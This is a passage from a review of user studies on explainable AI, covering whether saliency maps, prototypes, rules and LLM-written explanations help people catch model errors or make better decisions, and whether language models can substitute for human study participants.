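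In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use explanations to tell right outputs from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, mostly on a network that identifies birds. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Of the four explanation methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet colour the important parts of the picture, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. In one task, participants saw a single output with its explanation and judged whether it was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one, which they would do 25% of the time by guessing.

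| Method | Right outputs believed | Wrong outputs believed | Correct species chosen from four, when the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong outputs with every method. When they used Grad-CAM's maps to choose the species, they scored 71.2% if the network had identified it correctly and 26.4% if it had not, which is about what guessing would give.

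BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree were designed to produce their output through the steps they display, so their explanations are more faithful than Grad-CAM's, but this did not enable people to catch the models' errors. One reason may be that the models measure similarity differently from how people judge it. Participants' ratings of the similarity of ProtoTree's matches had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's own scores.

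Kim's team could not include a group without explanations, because with the names hidden that group would have had nothing to judge by. A birdwatcher who knew the species would probably have done better. Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one.

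### Predicting what the model will do

Explanations might still teach people how a model behaves, even if they don't reveal its errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested this with photographs that a classifier had mislabelled. Crowd workers saw a photograph and its correct label, and had to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options, the other four of which were random. For example, the classifier had labelled one photograph "shower curtain" when it showed a bathroom without one. Some workers also saw five saliency maps produced by three different methods.

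In two experiments, 150 workers made 3,800 submissions. In the first, workers with the maps picked the classifier's answer 73% of the time, and workers without them 81%. The second experiment used the same photographs in both conditions and kept the two groups of workers separate. Workers with the maps scored 63%, and workers without them 73%. The maps lowered scores the most when the classifier had confused two similar-looking things (66% with maps, 84% without) or had relied on the surroundings (41% with maps, 59% without).

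Shen and Huang did not establish why, but they suggest that saliency maps may be a poor format, or may work badly specifically when the classifier fails. The maps may also have distracted workers from using common sense, which was a good guide because the options were random and only one was likely to resemble anything in the picture.

Another possibility is that people can't recognise anything in the areas a map marks. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, measured this with Peek-a-boom, a game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. In their version, a saliency method took the first player's place. It uncovered the 5% of pixels that it ranked highest, and then more whenever the worker guessed wrong or answered "I don't know". About 3,200 workers played with 1,250 pictures of food and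 animals. If $a_i$ is the share of correct answers when a share $r_i$ of the pixels is visible, the method's score is the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1})$$

If workers recognise nothing on a blank screen and everything in a full picture, a method that lets them recognise half the pictures from 10% of the pixels scores 0.025 + 0.675 = 0.70. A method that lets them recognise a tenth of the pictures from the same 10% of the pixels scores 0.50.

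Grad-CAM did best, probably because it marks whole areas while the other methods mark scattered pixels or edges. Lu and colleagues also ran four automatic tests, which remove or keep the marked pixels and measure how well a classifier then performs. None produced the same ranking as the workers. This is not surprising, because the game measures how recognisable the marked areas are, while the automatic tests are meant to measure fidelity. A map that always marked the animal's face would score well in the game even if the classifier had relied on the grass.

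The best method also depends on the kind of picture. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, found that people easily recognised indoor scenes and landscapes from the areas that Grad-CAM marked, but had trouble with objects. With another method, XRAI, people recognised objects easily but had trouble with indoor scenes and landscapes. The researchers also had people choose the important areas, or recorded where they looked. People and the network differed sharply in how well they could classify pictures from those areas, so what a person considers important is a poor guide to what a network can use.

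The obvious worry about written rules is their length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people and analysed the results of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Participants read invented rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, a subject nobody knew beforehand. They used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether a changed fact would affect it.

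Longer rules slowed people down by around 10 seconds, and new concepts by around 20. The number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy. People also took longer when the rules defined a concept once and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time. This indirectly supports Celino's advice to use terms the audience already knows, although the experiments did not test familiar concepts.

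### Decisions made with a machine's help

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,500 people, using AI systems about as accurate as the participants so that each had a chance to correct the other. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added almost nothing to this improvement. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. No kind of explanation was significantly better than displaying the AI's confidence.

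*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations written by a language model that differed in how persuasive they were. On average, people relied more on the AI's predictions when the predictions came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate. In the groups given persuasive explanations, fewer people were more accurate than the AI, and decisions took longer.

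Two meta-analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone put such results in a wider context. They are *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) and *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only generative AI. Both use Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
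| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments with explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

AI agents searched for, read and coded the papers in the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The figure of −0.35 comes from the 171 results that also included the AI working alone.

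People tend to perform better with an AI's help, but when the AI is better than they are at a task, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, and together they reached 69%. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

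The newer result on explanations looks encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. It compares experiments with and without explanations, and the two sets may differ in other ways. The gains are also over people working alone, and the paper does not report a corresponding gain over the better of the person and the AI. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation can produce a gain over the person alone just by making them agree with the AI more often, as in the example of the filter that was right 90 times out of 100.

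### When the reader can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that a person working with an AI will outperform either one alone only if the explanation lets the person verify the AI's answer. In the paper's main example, an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights a path. Tracing the path is much quicker than solving the maze, and if the path goes through a wall, the person will notice.

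Suppose solving a maze takes a minute and tracing a path takes five seconds. Suppose also that an AI finds a valid path in 80 out of 100 mazes. A person can trace all 100 paths and then solve the other 20 mazes in about 28 minutes instead of 100, and get every maze right, compared with 80 for the AI alone. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in mathematics, whose solutions seem hard to find but are easy to check. However, an invalid path does not prove that the maze has no way out.

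Most explanations in the literature list the features that influenced a model. A judge who reads that a program gave weight to a defendant's age still can't check whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they performed just as well without explanations. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree.

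They also argue that fidelity is largely irrelevant to such decisions, because a path's validity doesn't depend on how the AI found it. This argument applies only to people who decide individual cases. Anyone who audits the system or contests its reasons still needs to know what it actually did.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, explain why so few explanations help people find errors. Let $f(X)$ be the true answer for a case $X$, and $g(X)$ the model's output. The model's error is

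$$z(X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(X) \neq g(X) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

How well people predict the model's output shows how well they understand $g$. Correct decisions show that they understand $f$, and accepting right outputs while rejecting wrong ones shows that they understand $z$. Most methods calculate an explanation from $g$ alone, so it can teach people about $g$ but adds no information about $f$. Readers need that information to tell where the two differ, and they have to supply it themselves. For example, LIME's word lists exposed the flaw in the newsgroup classifier because readers already knew that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism.

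In experiments, Chen and colleagues found that participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers kept them from using knowledge they could normally bring to the task. Participants also agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. The second result is also a warning, because a model that shares a person's mistaken intuition will seem especially trustworthy. Chen's team presents the experiments as support for its theory, not as a direct test of its theorems.

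### Explanations from knowledge graphs and crowds

The limit Chen and colleagues describe applies to explanations calculated from the model. A knowledge graph can add facts the model never had. A doctor who reads that tetracycline discolours growing teeth can better judge a program's advice, even if the program did not use that fact. For a single decision, it may be enough for the added facts to be true, relevant and easy to check.

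On this view, graph paths should help most with factual questions. Somebody who asks whether Paris is in Europe can follow the chain from Paris to Île-de-France, France and Europe, and look up any doubtful link. Paths should help least when the answer lies in the future, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. A drug prediction falls in between, because a doctor can check each link but not whether the drug will work. It is also dangerous for a program to look only for facts that connect the input to the output, because it can usually find some for a wrong output too.

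Crowd-made explanations vary more in how easily people can check them. A label such as "shower stall" lets people check whether the picture contains one. A crowd worker's paragraph about why somebody will enjoy a film gives them little to check, and may affect them more like the persuasive texts from language models.

At least four experiments measured what people decided or did, with mixed results. TxGNN's paths made experts more accurate, but perhaps only by making them agree more often. Musto and colleagues' broader properties raised trust without reliably helping people predict what they would like. Dragoni and Donadello's full messages were associated with healthier eating, but participants weren't randomly assigned to groups. When Lai and colleagues greyed out words that earlier participants had found irrelevant, decisions improved with one sample of film reviews but not significantly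 with another. Lai's experiment is the most informative because it measured overreliance directly. Researchers collected ratings for *Deep Reveal*'s labels and for crowd-written texts about films, but ratings can't show whether the explanations improve decisions.

### Evidence without a recommendation

If explanations mainly persuade people to accept a recommendation, one remedy is to leave the recommendation out, as in the evaluative AI that Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). A doctor examining a mole could ask the program for the evidence for and against melanoma, then for and against the mole being harmless. This also addresses the risk that a program will give evidence for only one side.

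Early results conflicted on whether showing people evidence improves their decisions. In *From Evidence to Decision*, people who received evidence for each hypothesis made better decisions than people who received a recommendation, took about as long, and relied less on wrong outputs. Decision quality was measured with the Brier score, the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Being 90% sure of something false scores 0.81, while being 60% sure scores 0.36. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants made little use of the evidence and seemed to think much like users of ordinary systems.

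Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present in each set. Some of the words were misleading. The AI's help came from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. To separate skill from caution, they used two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[Z(H) + Z(F)\bigr]$$

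$H$ is the share of real themes that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false themes they accept, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling real themes from false ones. A lower $c$ means the person needs less evidence to accept a theme.

Imagine two forensic analysts who each review 100 true matches and 100 false ones. The first confirms 77 of the true matches and 11 of the false ones. The second confirms 89 and 23, and so accuses about twice as many innocent people. Both make 34 mistakes and have a $d'$ of about 2.0, but $c$ is 0.24 for the first analyst and −0.24 for the second.

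Benk and Miller found no significant difference in accuracy between their five groups. The threshold $c$ did change:

| Help from the AI | Change in $c$ compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09, not significant |

The group that received both a recommendation and an explanation had the largest drop. Tools for exploring alternatives did not cancel the effect of a recommendation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no more stable.

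A lower threshold for saying yes could be welcome where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. People without AI needed strong evidence to accept a theme in this task, so some shift towards yes is not necessarily worse. But the shift was unintended, and a study that measured only accuracy would have missed it. People also took longer without a recommendation, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

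Another remedy keeps the recommendation but contrasts it with the answer the user would probably have given. Buçinca and colleagues designed such contrastive explanations because people's own skills often fail to improve, or even decline, when they rely on AI. They found that the explanations improved people's unaided skill. If Chen and colleagues are right that people need their own knowledge to notice a model's errors, this improvement should also reduce overreliance later, but it does not by itself establish that.

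### Testing on people, and on models in their place

Suh and colleagues' count showed that few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Zhang and colleagues searched eight databases for user studies of explanations in interactive systems and found 100 relevant articles. Kim and colleagues say the main obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design a study and its interface. Money is a smaller obstacle, as one of the studies in *HIVE* cost $70 for 50 participants.

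Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested models that can read text and pictures as stand-ins for human participants. In November 2026 they reported results for 14 models on adapted versions of five earlier studies. The models' tasks included improving a classifier, learning a rule from examples, and deciding when to follow an AI's advice. The researchers wanted to know whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order as people had.

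A stand-in does not have to match people's scores to get the order right. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average scores with two explanations, and $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$ the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them. The order is certain to survive if

$$|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

In one of the original studies, people who had learned from counterfactual explanations answered 63.6% of questions correctly, and people without explanations answered 59.0% correctly. A model that scored 20 percentage points higher than people in both conditions would still do better with counterfactuals. If it scored 15 points higher than people with counterfactuals and 20 points higher without explanations, it would get 78.6% and 79.0%, reversing the order. Models that stand in for people are therefore least reliable when two explanations have similar effects,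 which is when researchers most need a careful test.

The average rank correlation between models and people was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For the study of reliance on AI advice, it was 0.67. That study compared only three conditions, so swapping two adjacent conditions in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. In the study on improving a classifier, two of the models ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of people's order.

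Kenny and colleagues planned a second reliance task, in which participants judged short biographies, but left it out of the main results because the models did so well without advice that explanations could help little. Stronger models will probably have this problem on more tasks. A model that seldom needs advice is a poor substitute for a person who might follow bad advice, so models used in place of people may be weakest at predicting overreliance. Kenny's team recommends using models to narrow down candidate explanations before a test on people, and does not expect them to replace that test.
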